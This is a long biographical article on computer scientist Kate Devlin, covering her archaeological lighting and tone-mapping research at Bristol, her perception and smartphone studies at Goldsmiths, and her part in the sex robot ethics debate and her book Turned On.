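# Kate Devlin: from archaeological computer graphics to AI and society

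## Archaeology, computer science and the study of ancient light, to 2006

Kate Devlin is a computer scientist from Northern Ireland who studies how people use and respond to technology. She is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society at King's College London and, according to her staff page, chair-director of its Digital Futures Institute, which connects research on technology and society across the university. She trained first as an archaeologist, and her early research was largely about how lamps and candles lit ancient buildings and how to show that light faithfully on a screen.

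Devlin earned a BA in archaeology and an MSc in computer science and applications at Queen's University Belfast. The King's College London research portal dates them to 1997 and 1999 respectively. She took the MSc after deciding that archaeology offered her limited prospects. She then moved to the University of Bristol for a doctorate in computer science, which her 2026 CV lists as a PhD from 2000 to 2004 and the portal lists as a Doctor of Engineering. From 2004 to 2006 she was a postdoctoral research associate in Bristol's Department of Archaeology and Anthropology.

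### Measuring a flame

Computer scientists at Bristol had been working on archaeological graphics since 1994. In 2001 Alan Chalmers, Devlin's co-author on most of her early papers, won the university's first business plan competition with Duncan Brown of Southampton City Heritage Services. Their entry, ArchLight, was a system for producing highly realistic computer-generated environments.

Reconstructions of this kind were already becoming common on television and in museums. To make one, someone builds a three-dimensional model of the site and then renders it, using a program to compute an image from the model, its materials and its light sources. In *A new perspective on the past*, written for the newsletter of the Institute of Archaeologists of Ireland, Devlin and Chalmers (2002) warned that such an image could mislead by looking real without agreeing with the physical evidence. They wanted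 perceptual realism, which means that a viewer should see in the image what they would have seen in the real scene. Photorealism is a weaker standard, since an image can pass for a photograph and still show a room lit in a way it never was.

Reconstructions tended to neglect lighting. Standard modelling software based its lighting on daylight, fluorescent tubes or filament bulbs, so ancient interiors appeared in the steady, bright light of modern ones. Devlin, Chalmers and Brown wrote in *Predictive lighting and perception in archaeological representations* (2002), a paper for a UNESCO congress, that virtual environments had to be "more than pretty pictures" if archaeologists were to use them in research.

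The group's improved method began with making the lamps. In *Seeing the Light*, Devlin, Sundstedt and Chalmers (2003) describe how they and Bristol's archaeologists made tallow candles and reeds, beeswax candles, an animal-fat lamp and olive oil lamps. (Veronica Sundstedt was then a master's student in the department.) Each fuel burns with its own colour, which they recorded with a spectroradiometer, an instrument that measures how much light a source gives off at each wavelength without touching the flame. Those measurements replaced the software's built-in bulbs as the light sources in the computer model. The renderer then calculated how much light reached each surface straight from the flame, how much arrived after bouncing off other surfaces, and what colour it had picked up on the way.

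Ordinary modelling packages were not good enough for that last step. Their rendering methods typically gave no physically accurate or measurable results, as Gillibrand, also at Bristol, noted in *Maya to Radiance*. The alternative was Radiance, a program for simulating light in buildings. *A Conversion Pipeline*, a 2004 paper from Bristol, describes how to get a model of a medieval house into Radiance. A laser scanner accurate to under a millimetre captured the surfaces, the researchers could edit them in the modelling package Maya, and Radiance computed the light.

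The colour of the flame matters because a surface can only reflect light that falls on it. Marchant (2009) explained in *How the past really looked*, a post about Chalmers's later work, that candlelight contains very little blue compared with sunlight. Suppose, for illustration, that a blue patch of paint reflects 60% of the blue light that reaches it and 20% of the red. In light with 10 units of each, it reflects 6 units of blue and 2 of red. Beside a flame that gives 10 units of red and only 1 of blue, it reflects 0.6 units of blue and 2 of red, so more than three-quarters of the reflected light is red. Tinting a daylight picture orange will not reliably reproduce this, because the shift depends on the pigment and the fuel.

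### The House of the Vettii

Devlin's main case was the House of the Vettii in Pompeii. Its likely owners were Aulus Vettius Conviva and Aulus Vettius Restitutus, two freedmen who had become wealthy businessmen. Its wall paintings date from a redecoration after the earthquake of AD 62, and excavators uncovered them between 1894 and 1896. According to King's College London's *The House of the Vettii*, the paintings in one room off the atrium show architecture in yellow, with seated and standing figures.

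Devlin gave a talk on the frescoes, *Perception of Pompeii frescoes under realistic illumination simulations*, at a Bristol archaeology meeting in February 2001. The paper followed in November, at a graphics conference in Cape Town. In *Realistic Visualisation of the Pompeii Frescoes*, Devlin and Chalmers (2001) combined photographic records of the house with a three-dimensional model, which they lit with values from the spectroradiometer. They also discussed a way to capture a real flame and place it in the virtual scene, so that an animation could show the flicker of a lamp, which electric light practically lacks.

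Brown, standing in for Chalmers, presented the joint work at the first Radiance workshop in 2002 and finished with an animation of an oil lamp. Guglielmetti (2006) recalled in a post to the Radiance mailing list that the first question from the audience was a request to play it again.

An archaeologist could use the Vettii images mainly to learn how far modern lighting shapes judgements about the paintings. Yellow paint absorbs blue light and reflects much of the rest, so yellow and white reflect more similar light under a flame, which emits little blue, than they do at noon. Someone who thinks a painter relied on that contrast can compare renderings of the wall in daylight and by oil lamp. They can move the lamp, add another or change the fuel without bringing a naked flame near a fresco. *Light in a Neolithic dwelling* (Papadopoulos 2015), a study by archaeologists of a much older kind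 of house, likewise presents simulation as valuable because it lets researchers try alternative scenarios where the excavated evidence is incomplete.

Sundstedt's master's project applied the method to a larger building, with the sun as the main light source. Engineers had moved the Egyptian temple of Kalabsha in 1963 to save it from the rising waters of Lake Nasser. Working with Egyptologists, she placed a computer model of the temple on its original site, in its original orientation, and animated ten hours of sunlight on a day in January 30 BC. The Egyptologists could compare this with video shot at the present site in January 2003. She also modelled the interior lit by sesame oil lamps, with its hieroglyphs in the bright paint that has long since faded. Sundstedt, Chalmers and Martinez argued in *A high fidelity reconstruction of ancient Egypt* that anything less than the highest fidelity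 risked misrepresenting the past, and cited a course on recreating the past that Chalmers and Devlin had prepared for the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 2002.

None of this can prove how a place looked. The hearths, lamps, candles and windows that supplied the light can survive, but the light does not. Even if the renderer computes the path of the light correctly, someone has to decide how many lamps stood in the room, where they stood and whether the door was open. Photographs of a fresco record the paint as it survives, so any change in the pigment since antiquity passes into the model. Researchers can test the simulation by comparing it with a real room lit by a real lamp, but they cannot do that for first-century Pompeii. Devlin, Sundstedt and Chalmers accepted this, writing that archaeology should never expect a definitive explanation.

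Knowing how a room was lit is also different from knowing what it was like to be there. In work on the Basilica Portuense, a Roman building near the mouth of the Tiber, Earl and colleagues cite Devlin and Chalmers as an example of research into physically accurate lighting. They observe that researchers use the numerical soundness of such simulations to justify analysing spatial experience inside them. That is a large step, because a room that looks dim to us may not have seemed dim to a Roman who had never seen electric light. The simulations are more reliable for studying what people could physically make out, and later scholars have built on that. Campanaro's dissertation at Lund University combined accurate lighting simulation of another Pompeian home, the House of the Greek Epigrams, with historical evidence to study how people moved through the house at different times of the day and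 year.

### Fitting the light onto a screen

Physically accurate rendering software computes real light intensities, and in a lamp-lit room the flame may be many thousands of times brighter than a far corner. Monitors and printers of the time could show only a small part of that range. Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness in a scene to fit what a screen or printer can show. Devlin reviewed the existing techniques in a Bristol technical report in 2002, then developed a new one with Erik Reinhard, who had a PhD from Bristol and was by then at the University of Central Florida.

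The obvious solution is to divide everything by the same number until the brightest point fits. It works badly: the display has only 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and if the flame takes level 255 nearly everything else lands on the bottom few. Reinhard and Devlin, in *Dynamic Range Reduction inspired by Photoreceptor Physiology* (2005), started from the fact that the eye copes with the same difficulty. Every cell in the visual system can produce only a limited range of signals. The rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, come first in the chain, so some of the compression must happen there. Reinhard and Devlin took a formula that vision scientists had fitted to this response in 1979 and turned it into a tool for images:

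V = I / (I + (f × Ia)^m)

Here I is the intensity of the light at one pixel in one colour channel (red, green or blue). V is the output, between 0 and 1, and stands for the signal a light-sensitive cell would send. Ia is the adaptation level, the intensity to which that cell has adapted. The parameter f sets overall brightness. Its starting value is 1, and raising it darkens the picture. The exponent m controls contrast. Studies of the eye had put it between 0.2 and 0.9, and Reinhard and Devlin recommended a value of at least 0.3 and less than 1.

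The result depends heavily on the choice of Ia. The eye adapts partly to what is in front of it and partly to the scene as a whole, so the method lets the user blend the two with a weight called a. By default a is 1, and Ia is calculated for each pixel from that pixel alone. For a grey pixel, whose three channels are equal, this makes Ia the same as I.

If f = 1 and m = 0.5, a grey pixel with an intensity of 0.01 has an (f × Ia)^m of 0.1, the square root of 0.01, so V = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. A grey pixel with an intensity of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and one with an intensity of 100 gives 100 / (100 + 10), or about 0.91. The formula has reduced a range of 10,000 to 1 to a range of 10 to 1. The method then stretches the result to fill the display. The last two columns below show each pixel's final value with and without the formula, ignoring the usual correction for the monitor's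 own response.

| Intensity in the scene | V | Display level after tone mapping | Display level after simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 128 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 255 | 255 |

Simple division leaves the middle pixel almost black, while the formula moves it to the centre of the scale, with room on either side for detail. The value of m controls how strongly the formula compresses the brightness range. At m = 0.3, the same three pixels keep a range of about 25 to 1 before the final stretch. At m = 1, all three would come out at exactly 0.5 and the picture would vanish, so the recommended range stops below 1. The method estimates m from how light or dark the image is overall, and for these three pixels the estimate would be about 0.57.

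A fourth setting, c, controls colour correction. At 1, the three colour channels adapt separately, which removes a strong colour cast, as the eye partly does after a while in yellow light. The default of 0 applies no such correction. An archaeologist studying lamplight would have to choose this setting carefully, since the cast may be what they want to study.

Reinhard and Devlin's method was appealing partly because it was fast. It applies the same formula to every pixel and, apart from a few averages taken once for the whole image, ignores the other pixels. For a 1536 by 1024 pixel photograph of a desk, it took about 2 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer. A well-known method that adjusts each pixel by its surroundings took 29 seconds, and another of that type took 46. Several other whole-image methods were somewhat faster, the quickest by more than a second, so Reinhard and Devlin also argued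 for theirs on quality. They judged that its results rivalled those of the slower methods, without the halos those methods often leave around bright objects.

They made that judgement themselves, by eye. They tuned every method to show as much detail as possible in light and dark areas, then compared the pictures. For the picture of the desk, they even asked the photographer how dark the space underneath should be. They acknowledged that choosing between methods was "currently a matter of taste", and that their formula should not be read as a complete or predictive model of human vision. It was a practical tool, meant mainly for photographers and artists, and its results had to look plausible. Devlin and Chalmers had demanded more of archaeological images, for which a pleasing picture was not enough.

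Danny Robson later added the tool to GEGL, the open-source image-processing library used by the GIMP photo editor, partly by adapting code from an earlier open-source version. He described the tool's options as reasonably intuitive.

### The doctoral thesis and the light in the viewer's room

Devlin's doctoral thesis, *Perceptual fidelity for digital image display* (2004), is about the light in the room where somebody looks at a screen. Digital heritage appears in it as one possible application, alongside medical imaging. Devlin wrote the thesis at Bristol, but the Goldsmiths repository wrongly lists it as a Goldsmiths thesis of 2014. The repository entry dates from December 2015, when she was on the Goldsmiths staff.

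Its subject follows on from tone mapping. An image with the right values in the computer can still look wrong, because a monitor reflects the light around it as well as emitting its own. If a screen's white emits 100 units of light and its black emits 1, the contrast in a dark room is 100 to 1. A lamp that adds 9 units of reflection across the whole screen raises white to 109 and black to 10, so the contrast falls to about 11 to 1 and the picture looks faded. A reconstruction of a lamp-lit room would be affected more than most images, since much of it is dark and reflected light obscures dark tones first.

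The usual remedy was to measure the room's light with special equipment and then adjust the monitor or the room. A radiology department might manage that, but a museum or a small archaeological unit would often lack the money or the expertise. In *Visual Calibration And Correction For Ambient Illumination* (2006), the journal version of this work, Devlin, Chalmers and Reinhard instead used viewers' judgements of a test shown on the monitor to find out how much the surrounding light reduced the contrast they perceived. The approach comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Because viewers take the test in the same light in which they will look at the images, the result applies to that room and that screen. Devlin and her colleagues gave a long version of the procedure and a rapid one, which they presented as equivalent.

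Calibration only measures how much contrast is lost to the light in the room. The second part of the method adjusts the image to compensate, so that it should appear to have the same contrast in a bright room as in a dark one. Software cannot remove the light reflected from the glass. In the example above, the screen's contrast cannot exceed 11 to 1 while the lamp is on, so a correction can only make better use of the contrast that remains. The authors tested their correction in formal validation, described in the thesis as psychophysical studies, and concluded that the methods were easy to apply in practical settings and "accurate enough to be useful".

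## Goldsmiths: from human perception to the sex robot debate, 2006 to 2018

Devlin left Bristol in 2006 for a lectureship in the Department of Computing at Goldsmiths, part of the University of London. She became a senior lecturer in 2015 and stayed until 2018. According to Devlin's CV (2026), she was also treasurer of the AISB, the UK society for the study of AI, from 2014 to 2016.

At Goldsmiths her main field became human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use, perceive and respond to computers, but she continued to work on heritage for a time. In 2006 she and Alice Chuter published a paper on digital imaging in British archaeology. She later had a contract with Bloomsbury Sigma for a popular science book, *The Brightness of Things*, which was due in 2017 according to her profile on the website The Conversation. In 2018 she published a different book with Bloomsbury Sigma,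 *Turned On*, about sex robots.

### From colour to touch

In her 2014 heritage paper, *These people saw in colour, light and shade*, Devlin argued that archaeologists need to record and conserve colours correctly, and display them correctly on screen, because colour affects how people interpret a site. Her example was Adela Breton, a Victorian woman from Bath who set out for Mexico in 1900, aged fifty, and spent much of the next 23 years painting Maya ruins in watercolour. Between 2006 and 2010, a non-profit group called INSIGHT scanned buildings at Chichén Itzá with lasers and made virtual reconstructions. The scans captured the temples' shape, but the frescoes had lost their colours, and Breton's watercolours were the only record of them. The paper is a two-page abstract with no experiment, so it does not establish how closely Breton's colours matched the walls.

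In the same year, Devlin and Janet Gibbs, also at Goldsmiths, took on the more basic question of whether people perceive a scene on a screen in the same way as a real one. In *Investigating Sensorimotor Contingencies in the Enactive Interface*, they approached it through sensorimotor contingencies, the regular links between how someone moves and what they sense. For example, if you step to the left, a nearby chair shifts across your view faster than the wall behind it. On the sensorimotor view, perceiving means having a practical grasp of such links. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, call this grasp "embodied know-how" and add that few researchers had tried to define the theory's core concepts formally.

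Gibbs and Devlin noted that researchers rarely question the assumption that pictures and real scenes are equivalent. They thought differences in how a scene responds to the viewer's movement might explain why people perceive the two differently. When you step sideways, the chair and the wall in a photograph don't shift relative to each other, as they would in a real room. In a first-person computer game they do shift, but only because you pressed a key. The point also applies to Devlin's own Bristol work, since even if a renderer computes the light in a Pompeian room correctly, someone viewing the result on a monitor can't lean over to see behind the lamp.

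Sight is poorly suited to testing the idea, because most people have looked at pictures for almost as long as they have looked at the world. Gibbs and Devlin proposed using a simpler sense that nobody grows up with. Nagel and colleagues had built a belt called feelSpace, which indicates north by touch. They had also connected it to a computer game, with disappointing results. Gibbs and Devlin suggested that this was because the wearers had trained in the real world, where they turned by moving their bodies, and then took the test in a virtual one. They sorted the possible comparisons by whether the surroundings are real and whether people already have the sense.

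| | Real surroundings | Virtual surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A sense people already have | Ordinary sight | Pictures, films, computer games |
| A sense that a device adds | The belt worn while walking about; a blind person's white stick | The belt connected to a game |

They proposed training and testing people inside the game, then comparing the belt's wearers there with wearers in the real world. They also wanted to know whether the skill would survive moving the device from the waist to the wrist. They ran none of these experiments, so the paper offers a hypothesis and a plan. It also contains a useful warning about how long such trials should last. A woman who had lost her sight at 21 needed three months of constant practice before she could use a device that turns images into sound without concentrating on it. Most controlled trials had given people only hours of practice.

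Devlin's work with Karsten Seipp, who was writing a doctorate at Goldsmiths on using a phone with one hand, was more practical and did involve testing. Seipp (2015), in *Improving One-Handed Interaction with Touchscreen Smartphones*, thanked Devlin for "out-of-hours support, advice and guidance". The pair had already published *BackPat* (2014), on controlling a phone with patting gestures made off the screen. Their next problem was that a layout that suits a thumb may not suit an index finger, and the phone cannot directly detect which one is touching it.

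In *One-Touch Pose Detection on Touchscreen Smartphones*, Seipp and Devlin tried to work out from a single tap whether someone was using a thumb or an index finger. They divided the screen into 60 squares, each about 9 millimetres across, and had 27 people tap every square with each thumb and each index finger, both sitting down and walking. The phone recorded the size and duration of each touch and how far the phone rotated. Thumb touches registered as about 40% larger and lasted about 26% longer. Rotation differed most, averaging 235% more around one axis with a thumb than with an index finger. The thumb is on the hand holding the phone, so stretching it towards a distant icon tilts the device.

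Seipp and Devlin then trained several standard machine-learning programs on the data for each square and kept whichever did best there. They tested the result on 14 new people, who tapped icons on an imitation home screen. The system distinguished thumb from index finger 82.6% of the time when users were sitting and 71.1% when they were walking, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier system, GripSense, had reached 84.3%, but it needed four or five interactions. Seipp and Devlin's system distinguished the left hand from the right only about 62% of the time, which they judged unreliable. Even for a seated user, a phone that rearranged its screen for thumb or index finger after the first tap would choose the wrong layout about one time in six. Seipp and Devlin recommended combining the technique with extra sensors in the hardware.

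### Why she turned to sex robots

By the time the phone paper came out in November 2015, Devlin was already arguing in public about sex robots. These are humanlike machines built for sex or companionship, and most have been dolls with some speech and movement. Devlin (2018) wrote on the website UnHerd that she had been watching the market "for the past four years", which means she began in 2014.

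Devlin says her work on sex robots began with a conversation in a pub about whether anyone could make a robot that felt pain or emotion. She told Hogan (2019), in *Sex and Robots*, that the talk had moved on to whether a care robot should feel empathy and whether a robot could feel desire. In *Sextech Salon With Kate Devlin* (2018), an interview with the sex-toy company MysteryVibe, she said that developers often tried to imitate humans when they designed robots, and she wondered where sex fitted in, since it is among the most human things people do. She also told Hogan that archaeology had taught her to look at how societies react to new technology, from fire to the plough.

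Her publications suggest a later and more abrupt start. Her 2014 papers are about colour, perception and phones, and her earliest known article on sex robots dates from September 2015, the month a campaign against the robots began. The two accounts are compatible if she had already been interested for a year or so and the campaign prompted her to write. The connection with archaeology is also plausible, but she made it afterwards.

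She was used to public argument by then. In September 2013 she had written for The Conversation about sexism in the technology industry, prompted by an app called Titstare. In June 2015, after the Nobel laureate Tim Hunt made disparaging remarks about women in laboratories, she joked on Twitter that she could not chair a departmental meeting because she was "too busy swooning and crying". She discussed the episode with British broadcasters and continued to campaign for women in computing. In June 2016 she gave the first talk in a new Goldsmiths series called Queens of Tech. Goldsmiths (2016) advertised her talk as *My life with sex robots*.

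### The dispute over a ban

Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots at De Montfort University in Leicester, and Erik Billing, of the University of Skövde in Sweden, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015. They modelled it on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons.

In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson was responding to David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* had used prostitution as a model for how people might relate to such machines. She objected that a man who buys sex can ignore what the other person thinks and feels, and so treats her as a thing and only himself as a person. She argued that building machines on this model would reinforce that way of treating people. Levy had also suggested that robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson replied that dolls and vibrators already on sale had not done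 so, and cited figures showing that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. The campaign added on its website that sex robots would further objectify women and reduce human empathy, as quoted by the philosopher John Danaher in his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015).

Devlin agreed with part of this. In a Goldsmiths news item, *Campaign to ban sex robot research is "shortsighted"*, and then in *In defence of sex machines*, an article for The Conversation on 17 September, she wrote that men had designed these machines for men and that society already had enough sexism and objectification. She shared Richardson's view that roboticists needed to discuss the ethics of gender and sex, but she opposed a ban because it would stop that discussion before it had properly begun. She argued that a machine is a "blank slate" and that its designers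 could give it a different gender or none. It might also have uses in therapy, possibly including the treatment of sex offenders, for which researchers had proposed virtual reality. She saw the technology's infancy as a reason "to shape it, not ban it".

At a debate in London that November, she said that as a feminist she did not want to contribute to anything that harmed women, and that she could see why people feared these machines would, according to the transcript, Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines* (2015). But she thought a ban on all development smacked of "moral panic".

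It was never quite clear whether the campaign wanted a ban. *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, by Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, notes that a single article reported Richardson both as calling for a ban and as saying that people should simply examine what it means to make such machines. At the Web Summit in November 2015, according to The Irish Times, she called for a ban on robots that look human. The difference matters because a campaign for better design would have been close to what Devlin wanted. To show how rules might work, Danaher and his co-authors used the example of Roxxxy, a talking sex doll whose makers advertised a personality setting called "Frigid Farah", in which it showed some reluctance when its owner made advances. A regulator could prohibit that setting and require every robot to signal consent, while leaving the rest of the technology alone.

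Even then, Devlin and Richardson would still partly disagree, because Devlin's remedy deals mainly with how the robot looks and behaves, while Richardson objects to a relationship in which one side has wishes and the other exists to satisfy them. A robot of any gender, or one programmed to say yes, still fits that description.

Richardson answered her critics in general, without naming Devlin, in *Sex Robot Matters*, a 2016 journal article. People often asked her why she cared, since the robots were only things. She agreed that they were, and wrote that "there are really no sex robots" yet, just dolls with motors and programs. But she was concerned about the ideas that people drew on to make and sell them. She argued that if a practice is wrong between humans, it is wrong to extend it to machines. She pointed out that Levy recommended robots because prostitutes were often unconvincing in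 pretending to enjoy their work. She took this to show that the buyer wants to feel adored without having to consider anyone else. She and Devlin debated on Australian television in November 2016.

### What evidence there was

Both women agreed that the existing dolls were stereotyped, sexualised figures of women, which anyone could see by looking at the products. Neither side had direct evidence of how using them affected people. As late as July 2019, Bartneck (2019) remarked in *Sex Robots*, an episode of his podcast on human-robot interaction, that the field's conference had not published a single empirical study of people having sex with robots. There was little to study, since Devlin dated the first commercially available sex robot to the spring of 2018, and it could not move below the neck.

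Richardson therefore argued from prostitution and pornography. She quoted interviews in which men who bought sex compared it to renting a girlfriend or choosing from a catalogue, which is evidence that some buyers think this way. Danaher and his colleagues replied that she had chosen her evidence selectively. They cited a review of research on sex work which found that many regular clients and sex workers respected each other, and that only a minority of clients were violent. They also judged that the evidence was mixed on whether pornography leads to sexual violence. Richardson's figures on paying for sex do not settle whether substitutes reduce demand, because the number of buyers might have risen faster without substitutes.

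Devlin's hopes were no better supported. In *The rise of the 'sex robot'*, Devlin (2017) noted that virtual reality had helped some people with phobias and social anxiety, and that researchers in Montreal had tried it with sex offenders. But she described the Montreal work as monitoring, and later told Hogan that it measured arousal to judge whether rehabilitation had succeeded. It did not show that a robot could treat anyone. She also predicted that the benefits of sex robots would outnumber the risks if people developed them ethically, which nobody could yet know. In 2018 she wrote that there was no evidence that they would damage human relationships. This was a fair answer to confident predictions of harm, but a lack of studies is equally consistent with unmeasured harm.

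Her best evidence against the fear that men would practise violence on the dolls came from the owners. She reported that many took great care of their dolls and gave reasons for owning them such as a spouse's chronic illness or the collapse of an earlier relationship. This evidence was self-reported, and owners who mistreat a doll are probably less willing to talk about it.

Devlin and Richardson came closer to agreeing about childlike robots. Devlin called the idea abhorrent but argued in 2017 and 2018 that researchers should consider whether such machines had any clinical use. By 2019 she favoured regulation and told Hogan, "I don't think we can risk it". Richardson also had some influence on lawmakers on this issue. According to De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*, the sponsor of a 2017 US bill against childlike sex dolls and robots asked her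 for written evidence. The bill passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

### The conference and the hackathons

Levy and Adrian Cheok planned to hold their second congress on love and sex with robots in Malaysia in November 2015. The country's police chief declared it illegal, saying there was "nothing scientific" about sex with machines. Richardson's campaign had started only weeks earlier, but Danaher and his colleagues thought it unlikely that the campaign had caused the cancellation. The congress eventually took place at Goldsmiths on 19 and 20 December 2016, with Devlin as co-chair. She was also on the committee for the next one, which the organisers planned to hold at Goldsmiths in December 2017 but moved to another venue because of threats.

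Devlin also tried to show that the technology could take other forms. In 2016 she ran the UK's first sex-tech hackathon at Goldsmiths, an event where teams quickly design and prototype new devices, and she held a second in November 2017. More than 50 people took part in the two events. In her 2018 article she described blankets with sensors that stimulate the person underneath, inflatable tubes that hug and pulse, soft robotic tentacles that curl around the body, and vibrators that respond to hand gestures in the air. She wrote that the teams "envisaged" these devices, so some may never have got beyond an idea. She told Hogan that another team combined augmented reality with wearable devices so that users could feel what they saw.

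None of the designs Devlin described was a life-size doll, which supported her claim that a sex robot did not have to look like a woman. The designs also avoided much of Richardson's objection, since people are unlikely to mistake a blanket, for example, for a person or to learn from it how to treat one. They might not appeal to people who buy dolls, however. Devlin reported that these buyers often wanted companionship, and that the main attraction of the newest dolls would be an AI they could talk to. That AI was also available without the doll, as an app for a phone or tablet.

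## The move to King's and the book Turned On, 2018 to 2023

In September 2018, after twelve years in a computing department, Devlin moved to the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London as Senior Lecturer in Social and Cultural Artificial Intelligence. Digital humanities applies computing to subjects such as history and literature, and uses the methods of those subjects to study digital technology. Devlin had used computing to study the past at Bristol, but at King's she mostly studied the technology itself and how people understand it. One of her colleagues, a lecturer in "Cultural AI", studies how fiction and other creative work deal with AI, according to King's College London's *Eleonora Lima*.

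In her early years at King's College London, Devlin studied how societies react to technological change and what those reactions can tell us about emerging technologies, especially where people form relationships with machines, according to a biography from that time. She has taught human-computer interaction, the effects of AI on society, and programming for students from outside science and engineering. She writes in her CV that introducing these students to technical concepts takes "a particular translational approach". King's promoted her to Reader, the rank below professor, in 2021.

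### The argument of Turned On

Bloomsbury Sigma published *Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots* on 18 October 2018, a few weeks after Devlin arrived at King's. She later told New Humanist in a podcast interview that she wrote it partly because of tabloid headlines about robots replacing women. In the book, she argues that the idea of a sex robot is much older than the headlines implied, that the machines are much cruder than they implied, and that designers would do better to stop copying women's bodies.

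The history in *Turned On* starts with Laodamia, who in Greek myth commissions a bronze likeness of her dead husband and takes it to bed. According to Bill Capossere's review in Fantasy Literature, the book goes on to discuss a Spartan king's mechanical copy of his wife, a life-size automaton that played twelve tunes on the flute, and the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine that turned out to be a hoax. It also covers vibrators, science fiction and modern robots.

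*A methodological reckoning*, a critique of how researchers study sex dolls, names *Turned On* as one of three much-cited books that use a long history to justify a subject others might dismiss as frivolous. It adds that the standard accounts of that history contain serious errors. Many repeat that the first sex dolls were *dames de voyage*, cloth figures that sailors made for long voyages. Ruberg (2022), in *Sex Dolls at Sea*, looked for evidence of them and concluded that the earliest commercial dolls were inflatable rubber ones from the late nineteenth century. Palach (2025), reviewing *Sex Dolls at Sea*, mentions Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots* among the books that include the sailors' story. Devlin's argument does not depend on that story. She told New Humanist that the ancient accounts were stories, and that people had tried to build an artificial partner only in the past few years.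 She uses the myths mainly to show that the wish for one is old, and they are good evidence of that.

She visited Abyss Creations in California, the maker of the RealDoll, to see what the machines could do. She had expected the dolls' exaggerated bodies to annoy her, but she admired the workmanship and wrote that she was "conflicted". The company's chief executive, Matt McMullen, showed her Harmony, a silicone doll with a robotic head. The head could turn, blink, smile and hold a simple conversation in a soft Scottish accent, all controlled from an iPad app. Someone had to prop up the rest of the doll. According to The Irish Times' *Robot love*, the head would cost $8,000 to $10,000 and a body at least $6,000 more.

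Owners could set Harmony's personality to flirtatious, loving or jokey, which Devlin compared to programming a partner on demand. A rival called Samantha, by the Barcelona engineer Sergi Santos, had sensors that detected touch and triggered approving vocal responses. Devlin thought Santos meant well but wasn't convinced by his approach.

It is unclear whether anyone could simply buy one of these robots. Devlin had dated the first commercial model to spring 2018, but when her book appeared, The Irish Times described Abyss as still getting ready to ship. During the pandemic, she told New Humanist that there were only prototypes. Perhaps the company had been taking orders.

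The book also explains how machine learning works, and why Devlin did not expect a conscious robot soon, if ever. A program can learn to pick out a cat in a photograph without knowing what a cat is. AI and Faith's review of *Turned On* concluded from this that Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, was pure fantasy. But Devlin said in Big Issue North's *Data dating* (2018) that the relationship in the film was "perfectly feasible". Both can be right, because a person can fall in love with a program that feels nothing. Devlin cited research by Julie Carpenter on US military teams, some of whom held funerals for their bomb-disposal robots even though they knew the robots were machines.

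If people can become attached to a bomb-disposal robot, a companion does not need a human face. Devlin argues for other shapes partly on engineering grounds. Convincing human bodies are very hard to build, and bodies that look almost human tend to repel people, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. An abstract object avoids this problem because its owner can project human qualities onto it. It is also not another idealised woman for male customers, and it looks less like a rival to anyone's partner. In the book she suggests "a velvet or silk body" and "tentacles instead of arms". In Interview's *Will Sex Robots Cure The 'Incel' Phenomenon?* she described a smart-fabric sleeping bag that would measure the user's heart rate, sweat and muscle movement and adjust how it hugged or vibrated in response.

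She told New Humanist that money was an obstacle because many venture capitalists will not invest in anything sexual. She also complained of a double standard at the Consumer Electronics Show, which had given a robotic vibrator company an award and then refused to let it exhibit, although the show had welcomed a sex robot.

### Consent, loneliness and the law

Devlin argued that nobody needs consent from an object. If machines ever became conscious, people would have to rethink that completely, and she warned that they might not notice machine consciousness, as they had long failed to recognise sentience in animals. The more immediate fear is that someone who gets used to ignoring consent with a robot will ignore it with people, but she said there was no evidence of this.

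Devlin was more worried about deception. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that made phone calls with enough "hmm"s and pauses to pass for a person. Devlin told The Irish Times that people should be able to tell what is real and what is not. Doll owners and most people who chat to Alexa can tell. Paro, a robotic seal used in care homes, is a harder case because some residents with dementia may not realise what it is. In the book, Devlin reported both this objection and the evidence in Paro's favour. Studies had found that it calmed residents and drew them into group activities. In one study, residents interacted more with Paro than with the home's dog, and more with each other when Paro was there than when the dog was.

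Devlin told Big Issue North that technology might help people who would otherwise go without company, because "there aren't enough humans to go around". She included sex in this, since surveys showed that some people in their eighties and nineties still wanted it and nursing homes did nothing to make it possible. She said machines should add to human contact rather than replace it. Whether they do depends on who is paying, though, since a care home could buy a robot seal for its residents while keeping all its staff, or buy one to make up for staff it had cut.

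Devlin saw no evidence to support the total ban that the Campaign Against Sex Robots wanted, but by October 2018 she thought any regulation should deal with childlike robots. Importing child-sized sex dolls into the UK was already illegal, and prosecutors had brought cases. She told Big Issue North that the robots were "not a big threat" because nobody could sell them publicly. That seems optimistic, since people had managed to buy the dolls.

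### The reviews, and the evidence from owners

Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called it "immensely absorbing and provocative", and several others praised the jokes. They disagreed about how fair it was. Mark Wolverton, in Undark's *The Brave New World of Sex Robots* (2019), enjoyed the book but thought Devlin sometimes slipped into "somewhat heavy-handed feminist polemics". He was not persuaded, for example, that male objectification alone explained why most of the dolls were idealised women. AI and Faith's reviewer called her "scrupulously even-handed", partly as a complaint, and pointed out that the book largely leaves unanswered the questions raised in the introduction, such as whether sex with a robot is cheating and whether robots will destroy relationships. Capossere also noticed this, but thought it was right for a technology that barely existed.

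Book Marks quotes two more mixed reviews of *Turned On*. The reviewer for the magazine *Engineering & Technology* thought the first half covered familiar ground and preferred the second, while the reviewer for *The Times* found the book "a bit shapeless".

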